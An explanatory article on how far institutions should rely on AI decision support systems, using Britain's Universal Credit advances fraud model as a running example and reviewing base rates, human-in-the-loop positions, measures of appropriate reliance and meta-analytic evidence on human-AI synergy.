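# How far institutions should rely on AI decision support systems

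## What is an AI decision support system, and where is it used?

An AI decision support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft to use in making a decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for benefit claims. People who apply for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they need help with bills before the first payment. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before any money goes out. DWP has used it since around 2022 and trained it on its own data about past fraudulent claims, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. The classifier gives each claimant a risk score based on how likely fraud is, and a score above a set level flags the request for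 a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion, in the 2024–25 financial year. By comparison, Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's permanent secretary told MPs staff had rejected only around 7,000 flagged requests in three years, for a direct saving of under £5 million.

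### Where support shades into automation

With decision support, a person formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person having weighed the case. The word "weighed" matters, because a person can sign off a case without weighing it. In EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists a common mistake: the belief that no decision is automated so long as a human supervises. By the time a recommendation reaches the screen, the software has already selected data, drawn inferences from them and narrowed the options. An operator who accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it adds nothing, and the process amounts to an automated one. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. (The law has tests of its own for when a decision counts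 as automated.)

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether they were making the decisions themselves, because an officer may agree with a score after reading the file or without reading it, and the records look the same either way. The EDPS advises that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer (the institution that uses the system) should treat the system as if it ran on its own and build oversight to match, whatever the system is called.

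Systems that rank or filter cases can also automate some decisions while supporting others, because the person never sees the cases left out. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter chooses among the names on it, but the applicants left off were in effect rejected automatically. Similarly, DWP's model supports a caseworker's review of cases above the threshold, but the score alone rules out that review for cases below it.

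### Outputs and the software behind them

How much a person can check depends on the form of the output. A score reduces a case to one number, but staff can still read the file alongside it. A ranking puts cases in order, and staff who are short of time may never reach the bottom. DWP uses a crude ranking for messages from claimants. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that flags wording that may point to a risk of harm, so that case managers can answer those messages first. Case managers can also add or remove flags by hand.

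A recommendation names an action, such as a treatment or a refusal, which becomes the default unless the person finds reasons against it. A summary is read in place of the file, so omissions are hard to notice without checking the original. A draft can supply the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In Korea, for example, a system drafts government requests for proposals and checks them against procurement rules. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that it cut preparation time by 70%.

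The oldest of these systems apply fixed rules written in advance, such as ending a benefit when income exceeds a limit. Anyone with the rulebook can trace the result. A statistical score adds up a modest number of facts, each with a weight that analysts estimated from past cases. Machine learning finds the patterns itself, often across far more variables, which can improve the prediction but usually makes a particular score harder to explain. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text, so they are suited to writing summaries and drafts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined 200 government uses of AI for *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* and found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and little generative AI.

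An agent is typically a language model that can also use other software and carry a task through many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A risk score only predicts, while an agent can recommend, decide and execute. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a lender's agent that reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes freezing accounts, with people reviewing about three hundred proposals a day. If one person reviewed them all in eight hours, each proposal would get about a minute and a half.

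### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in cases and produces results. Darapaneni and colleagues identify the work each position suits and how it tends to fail.

| Position | What the person does | Suits | Tends to fail through |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each case | Bail, diagnosis, large loans | Rubber-stamping under heavy volume |
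| On the loop | Monitors and intervenes in exceptions | Fraud alerts, content moderation | Fading attention, too many alerts |
| Over the loop | Sets aims and reviews totals | Approving a system for use, periodic audits | Late discovery of harm to individuals |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) treats the difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" as one of kind rather than degree, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision is made without their approval, and on the loop if the decision goes through unless they stop it. Someone who must sign off on each decision is therefore in the loop, however perfunctory the sign-off, while someone who has ten minutes to veto a decision is on the loop.

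Baum and Laux then divide the "on" position by timing. Live monitoring can still change the current case, while periodic review and limits set in advance can change only later ones. The last two correspond to what others call "over the loop".

One person can hold all of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the human confirms each lane change, can overrule the choice of route, and adjusts the emergency brake's sensitivity beforehand because braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene. DWP divides the positions between people. Caseworkers are in the loop for flagged requests, and the officials who assess a year's results for fairness are over the loop.

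Governments use different terms for human oversight. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms* defines "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", the last for systems that operate with no human interaction. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data protection commission, uses "over the loop" for a supervisory role that others would call "on the loop". A promise of "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the human has to do.

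### Thresholds, errors and base rates

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as positive. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and its tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
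| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 flagged honest claims are false positives, and the 200 unflagged fraudulent claims are false negatives. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged claims, about 14%, are fraudulent, so a caseworker who opens a flagged file will usually be looking at an honest claim.

The reason is the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high catch rate among the few who cheat. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudulent claims that the tool catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

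*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the same tool is used in an office where 10% of claims are fraudulent instead of 1%, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent rises from 14% to 64%. A deployer therefore learns little from a provider's test results until it knows its own base rate. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because at the 1% rate the tool classifies 94.85% of claims correctly, while a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

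The tool is still useful. Staff who picked claims at random would find fraud in 1% of them, and they are 14 times as likely to find it in a flagged claim. But a flag does not mean the claimant is probably guilty.

Changing the threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. The office has 1,590 flags to review instead of 5,750, with 38% of them correct, but it misses 400 fraudulent claims instead of 200. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does. For a Universal Credit advance, a false negative loses public money, on average under £600 judging by DWP's totals, while a false positive can delay money for someone who has asked for help with the bills.

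Official performance claims need the same treatment. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* describes the advances model as about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. If the control group were a random sample in which 2% of requests were high-risk, about 6% of the requests flagged by the model would be high-risk. Data on another DWP system, obtained by the Guardian and relayed in AMLP Forum's *DWP algorithm identifies 200,000 individuals for potential fraud and error*, showed directly that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. The remaining third is well above the 14% in the worked example, but the system's flags still led to needless investigations of more than 200,000 people.

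### How widely institutions use AI

Official figures cover all AI uses, including decision support. US federal agencies report theirs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which publishes an inventory. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two apparently use different counts for that year. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies consolidate their reporting of common commercial products, so the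 true number is higher.

Agencies marked 445 of the uses as "high-impact", a label for AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. The previous year's test was wider and included AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their flag when the test changed, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. But a tool that determines what officials look at first can shape many outcomes without being the principal basis for any of them.

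The OECD's survey of governments found that 35 of the 36 member countries that took part used AI. The United States and Germany did not take part, and most of the data are from 2023 and 2024. About 86% of countries used AI for internal processes, 75% in public services and 36% in policymaking. The closest measure of decision support is the share that used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions, which was 42%. In a separate collection of 200 government uses of AI, the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* found that 45% aimed to improve decisions, interpretation or forecasting, but the collection is not a representative sample.

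OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023, with 52.0% of large firms using it compared with 17.4% of small ones. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives almost the same figure for the EU, 20.0%. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms, in which around 70% reported some use of AI but only 7% reported significant use. The figures evidently depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as use.

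### Why institutions adopt these tools

Institutions use these systems to save time and money. DWP's message flags replaced a manual process that took more than 24 hours. The OECD reports that Brazil's Alice system, which screens public purchases for signs of fraud, cut audit processing from 400 days to 8. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, points to savings on simple but laborious work. However, these are selected successes, and only 10 of the 36 governments in the OECD survey report measuring what their AI achieves. Institutions also want consistency, and a fixed model gives the same facts the same score regardless of who handles the case or the time of day.

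The case for accuracy is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of a simple statistical formula, on matters such as who would reoffend or respond to treatment. In all but one, the formula did as well or better. Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies in 2000. The formula was clearly more accurate in nearly half, the two were roughly equal in about as many, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. The usual explanation is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, whereas people change the weights from case to case and are swayed by details that predict little. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his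 leg should overrule it.

These studies compare a formula working alone with an expert working alone. They are strong evidence that statistical prediction is worth considering, and if anything they favour automation over decision support. They do not test a third arrangement, in which a caseworker sees a flag on the screen and then makes the decision. The results of that arrangement depend on whether the caseworker relies on the flag appropriately.

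## What counts as relying on AI advice the right amount?

An institution that wants to judge or train its staff fairly needs a standard for reliance that depends on what they could tell at the time. Many studies use some version of a simpler definition, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Its weakness is that a caseworker looking at a flag doesn't know whether the flag is right, and wouldn't need it if they did.

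### Trust, reliance and decision quality

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A survey of how much staff trust a tool is therefore a poor guide to how they use it.

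Reliance is also different from decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times and a person follows it seven times. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If they follow all three wrong recommendations and override three of the right ones, four decisions are right. Someone who chose at random which seven to follow would get 5.8 right on average. In each case the person agrees with the AI 70% of the time, which matches the AI's accuracy, but the share of right decisions ranges from 40% to 100%.

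A very low rate of agreement can show that staff are doing worse than the AI would alone. If an AI is 90% accurate, it makes ten mistakes in 100 yes-or-no cases. Staff who override 25 recommendations can correct at most those ten, so they must also overturn at least 15 correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues show that with such a system, people who follow fewer than 80% of recommendations always do worse than the AI alone. For an AI that is 70% accurate, the limit is 40%. Above the limit, the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether staff are helping.

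People can rely on AI advice perfectly and still make poor decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of two people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, so they accept every correct answer and sort the remaining images themselves. One is 80% accurate alone and reaches 82% with the AI, while the other improves from 50% to only 55%.

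### What happens when the person and the AI disagree

To find out what advice changes, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a first judgment, show the advice, and let the person revise. They then calculate two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
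- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person does not switch.

Suppose caseworkers judge 1,000 cases before seeing the AI's advice, with these results.

| First judgment | AI's advice | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

The caseworkers alone get 800 cases right and the AI alone gets 850. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either had it would get 950. If nobody changes an answer the AI has confirmed, only the 250 disagreements matter.

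Caseworker A has a relative AI reliance of 0.9 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4. A gets 875 cases right, made up of the 700 that both the caseworker and the AI had right, 135 of the 150 that only the AI had right, and 40 of the 100 that only the caseworker had right. Caseworker B has measures of 0.7 and 0.4 and gets 700 + 105 + 40 = 845 right. Both do better with the AI than the 800 they would get right without it, which researchers call augmentation. Only A also beats the AI alone, which is synergy. The AI alone gets 850 right, so the institution would get five more cases right by using it without B.

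If *a* is relative AI reliance and *s* is relative self-reliance, the pair beats the AI when 700 + 150*a* + 100*s* is more than 850, or

150*a* + 100*s* > 150.

This is the same as 100*s* > 150(1 − *a*), which means the caseworker must get more cases right by rejecting wrong advice than they get wrong by rejecting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues state the condition in this form for any number of cases. (If the person is more accurate than the AI, synergy requires beating the person's own score instead.) With *a* at 0.9, any *s* above 0.15 is enough. With *a* at 0.7, *s* has to exceed 0.45, and B falls just short. If *a* is a third or less, no amount of self-reliance is enough.

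The formula also shows why agreeing with the AI "about the right amount" can't produce synergy by itself. If a caseworker switches in the same share *q* of disagreements whether or not the advice is right, then *a* = *q* and *s* = 1 − *q*, and the total is 800 + 50*q*, which never exceeds the AI's 850. To do better, the caseworker has to tell right advice from wrong. B can do this a little, switching to 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, but not well enough to exceed 850.

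Studies that don't record the caseworkers' first judgments miss most of this. They would find that A agreed with 98% of the AI's right recommendations and B with 95%, because the 700 easy cases far outnumber the others. They would also count each caseworker as over-relying on 110 wrong recommendations, although in 50 of those cases the caseworker had already made the same mistake unaided. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that without measuring performance before the advice, researchers cannot separate reliance from what would have happened anyway.

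Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online, who sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which means they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all and hardly able to tell when they should, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Their average accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

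*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) expresses this comparison as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, where 1 is no better than chance. The hotel-review participants had a ratio of about 1.05. Another group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, had a ratio of about 1.27, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. Although their stated trust in the AI was no higher, seeing the highlighted words apparently changed how they relied on it.

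Asking people for a first judgment, before they see the AI's advice, can anchor them to their own answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest may explain the low rate of switching in their experiment. It also differs from practice in most offices, where staff see the score and the file together. A deployer that wants these measures therefore has to arrange to collect first judgments, at least for a sample of cases.

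Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Ten only compared final decisions with the correctness of the advice, and ten used the Schemmer approach. The other two used a scheme that also classifies cases where the person and the AI agree at first, so it can record, for example, when someone abandons a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Thirteen of the 22 measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, the rejection of good advice that was part of B's problem in the example. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so it's unclear how well the results apply to judges or doctors.

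### Why outcomes mislead

The Schemmer measures still grade people by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it rewards luck. Suppose a bank receives identical loan applications from two borrowers, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome means the loan officer was right to follow the advice for the borrower who repaid and wrong to follow it for the one who defaulted.

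In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Someone who is unsure and follows the AI has made a sensible choice, even in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate only when it can be expected to do better than the person.

The crudest basis for this expectation is the overall track record, which leads people to follow whichever is better on average, the human or the AI. This can't produce synergy, but it is the best anyone can do if the AI's mistakes have no recognisable pattern. When there is a pattern, people can do better by considering the details of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, trust a camera's automatic exposure except in unusual scenes such as snow, where they know it errs. The recommendation itself may also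 help. If a system rarely raises a false alarm, staff can accept its positive results and spend their time checking the negative ones.

Institutions still need outcomes from many decisions to learn where their systems and staff tend to fail, but outcomes are a poor basis for praising or blaming a single decision. They are also often incomplete, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a sensible-looking strategy can make decisions worse if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's.

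### The best anyone could have done

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a measurement. It compares people with an ideal reasoner who sees the case, the person's judgment and the AI's recommendation. The ideal reasoner knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. Its average score, *R*, is the benchmark. The baseline, *R*₀, is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person. The difference, *R* − *R*₀, is the most that combining the two can add.

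A real person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate a further score, *R*ₘ, for an ideal reasoner who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. If the person's actual score is *B*, then

- *R* − *R*ₘ is the loss from relying the wrong amount (reliance loss), and
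- *R*ₘ − *B* is the loss from failing to tell cases apart (discrimination loss).

They divide both by *R* − *R*₀, so that a loss of 1 wipes out everything the combination could have added.

Suppose the caseworkers' 250 disagreements with the AI fall into two recognisable kinds. The AI is right in 133 of the 165 ordinary files, and the caseworker is right in 68 of the 85 unusual ones. The best policy is for caseworkers to follow the AI on ordinary files and their own judgment on unusual ones, which gives 700 + 133 + 68 = 901 right decisions. Nobody could reach 950, because nothing in the files identifies the 49 cases this policy gets wrong.

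| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which they follow the AI | 195 | 165 |
| Right decisions | 875 | 845 |
| Best possible at that rate of following | 883 | 901 |
| Lost by relying the wrong amount | 18 | 0 |
| Lost by failing to tell cases apart | 8 | 56 |

B follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal reasoner would and still does worse than the AI alone. B needs to learn which files are unusual, and telling B to trust the system more, or less, would not help. A is good at choosing between cases but follows the AI about 30 times too often, so a general warning might help A.

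Guo and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

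In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from their judgments. The lack of synergy there is hardly evidence that participants used the AI's advice badly. The third experiment asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right overall rate of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling cases apart.

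The benchmark is only as accurate as the estimate of what an ideal reasoner could know. When every case is a different text, no two are alike enough to count how often the AI is right in a given kind of case. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used a method that in effect lets the ideal reasoner know the answers, which sets the benchmark too high. They report that a cruder method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who settles on a figure in between.

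### Whether participants had a fair chance

An experiment can only show that people chose badly if they had enough information to choose well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that most experiments don't provide that information. The paper examines 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The tasks had right answers in 39 of them, and all 39 included conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the experiment, and only seven did so in every version.

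One of their illustrations is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants know that it is 80% accurate and that they lose 50 cents for each mistake. The researchers don't tell them how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings are correct, and participants should heed them. If only 5% are delayed, the base-rate formula from the previous section shows that just 17% of its warnings are correct. The researchers might then judge participants who heeded the warnings to be over-reliant, when those participants had only guessed that delays were more common.

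The hotel-review experiment has the same weakness. Schemmer and colleagues diagnosed severe under-reliance, but they had not told participants how accurate the AI was. Half of its advice in the test was wrong, and participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so it was reasonable for them to stick with their own judgment.

Hullman and colleagues argue that if researchers rely on participants' own knowledge of flights or hotels instead of spelling everything out, the experiment tests whether participants' background beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They claim only that calling a choice a mistake requires some account of what the right choice was, not that people reason like ideal statisticians.

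Their objection limits what these experiments prove about bias, but it doesn't undermine simpler findings. If researchers randomly give some people AI advice and those people decide more accurately, then the advice helped. Outside the experiments, an office that never tells its staff the tool's base rate or error rates has put them in the same position as the flight bookers, and it should supply those numbers before trying other remedies for their mistakes.

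### When there is no verdict to accept or reject

All of these measures need a known correct answer, which many institutional decisions don't have. Two managers can reasonably disagree about which of two good applicants to hire. If a researcher treats past decisions as the correct answers, the result measures agreement with earlier managers rather than the quality of the choice. Numerical advice causes a milder problem, because people can move part of the way towards it. Someone who first estimates a repair at £1,000, sees an AI estimate of £2,000 and settles on £1,500 has moved halfway. Researchers call this share the weight of advice, and by itself it doesn't show whether the person was right to move that far.

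The measures are also harder to apply to language models. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had developed them mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers, where a person accepts or rejects the advice. A language model's summary of a benefit claim may state nine facts correctly and omit a tenth that decides the case. The Schemmer measures can't classify a caseworker's use of that summary as following right or wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people often use models for career choices and ethical judgments, where over-reliance is harder to detect because there is no clear benchmark.

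One way to judge reliance on partly correct advice is to score the person's work instead of the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts reliance on a language model as appropriate if following its advice improved the person's performance. This test requires someone to score the work before and after the advice. It is also strict, because switching to a different but equally good answer counts as over-reliance.

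Other researchers have resorted to self-reports. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat with a language model or an ordinary dashboard of charts. Because the dashboard made no recommendations to accept, the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each system for later decisions. This willingness is closer to trust than to reliance. The researchers also measured accuracy directly, and neither system had a consistent advantage.

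The right amount also depends on what the person is supposed to get out of the work. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures how much programmers rely on an AI tool and how well they understand the resulting software. Heavier reliance was weakly correlated with poorer understanding (−0.145). But 11 participants relied heavily on the tool and still understood the software well, and five of them reported using it for features they didn't know how to build. For someone who is learning, a level of reliance that would otherwise look excessive may be fine.

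An institution that can't measure how much its staff rely on AI summaries can still test whether the summaries help. It can give the same files to two groups of staff, one with the summaries and one without, and have experienced colleagues assess the decisions without knowing which group made them.

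## Do people with AI advice do better than people or AI alone?

People with AI advice usually do better than people without it, but on average they do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored the work in several ways, which gave 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

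The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

*M*₁ is the average score with AI, *M*₂ is the average score it is compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small experiments exaggerating differences. Suppose people alone get 70% of cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A *g* of 0.64 then means that people with AI get about 76.4% right, a gain of 6.4 points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same *g* would mean a gain of 3.2 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

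| People with AI compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy on creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

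About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when paying or refusing a claim. Only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text. The confidence interval for creation tasks includes zero, so the apparent gain may be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation often combines knowledge that people have with routine filling-in that AI does well, so each can do a different part of the work.

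Almost 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular office. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign for synergy.

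### Why it matters who is better alone

Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the split.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the fake-review task, people gained 14 points with the AI's help but would have gained 18 by copying its answers. On the bird task, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to defer to the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review will find it hard to tell when the AI has misjudged one.

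The original experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) assigned about 25 online workers to each version of each task. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer in 22 of 30 cases. The 69% and 90% evidently come from workers who also saw warnings about the kinds of case it usually got wrong. For reviews, the warnings covered very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. A review is either genuine or fake, so a worker who reversed the AI's verdict on the ten reviews of these kinds and followed it on the other twenty would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The workers apparently didn't know what to do with the warnings. On one pair of similar woodpeckers, by contrast, workers who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse than workers with no AI, but those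 who also saw the warning did not.

The experiment is also limited because Cabrera and colleagues told the workers that the AI was 90% accurate, which made some over-reliance reasonable. People who outperform an AI don't always do better with its help. On a third task, classifying satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time alone, and the AI made no significant difference.

Another possible reason for the split is that people tend to keep their first answer. This does little harm when they are better than the AI, because they need to switch only when unsure. When the AI is better, the same habit leads them to override it too often. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians answered before and after seeing AI advice. In three sets, clinicians with AI advice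 did better than either clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians' first answers were slightly more accurate than the AI's. In the other four, the AI was better alone, and when clinicians overrode it, they were wrong more often than right.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages experts from correcting it. Their counts suggest something closer to the opposite. Radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, but were right in only 202 of the 440. In all four sets, clinicians kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements. They corrected the AI often enough, but in the wrong cases. (The AI advice in these four sets was simulated.)

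### Why their errors have to differ

People who always know when to defer to an AI still can't outperform it if they make the same mistakes it does. In the previous section's example, caseworkers alone got 800 of 1,000 cases right and the AI got 850. Together they could get at most those 850 right, plus any of the other 150 that the caseworkers got right.

| How the errors overlap | AI wrong, caseworker right | Most the pair could get right |
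|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 150 | 1,000 |
| Unrelated errors | 120 | 970 |
| The earlier example | 100 | 950 |
| Caseworkers share all the AI's errors | 0 | 850 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so an institution can't tell from the accuracy of its staff and of an AI whether combining them is worthwhile. It has to compare their answers case by case. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied what determines the gains when a formula combines the judgments of people and image classifiers. Such a formula can use differences in their errors without anyone having to decide which to trust.

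The errors of people and language models seem to overlap considerably. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

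Byun and Wilder also worked out when someone who is unsure of an AI's quality can still be certain of gaining from it. In their basic model, where errors follow a bell curve, the condition is

*γ* < *δν*.

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *ν* is the share of variation in the person's judgments that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or negatively related, any AI known to be at least somewhat informative meets the condition. If they are positively related, the AI has to be better or the person worse to meet it, which brings the argument for using the AI closer to an argument for replacing the person.

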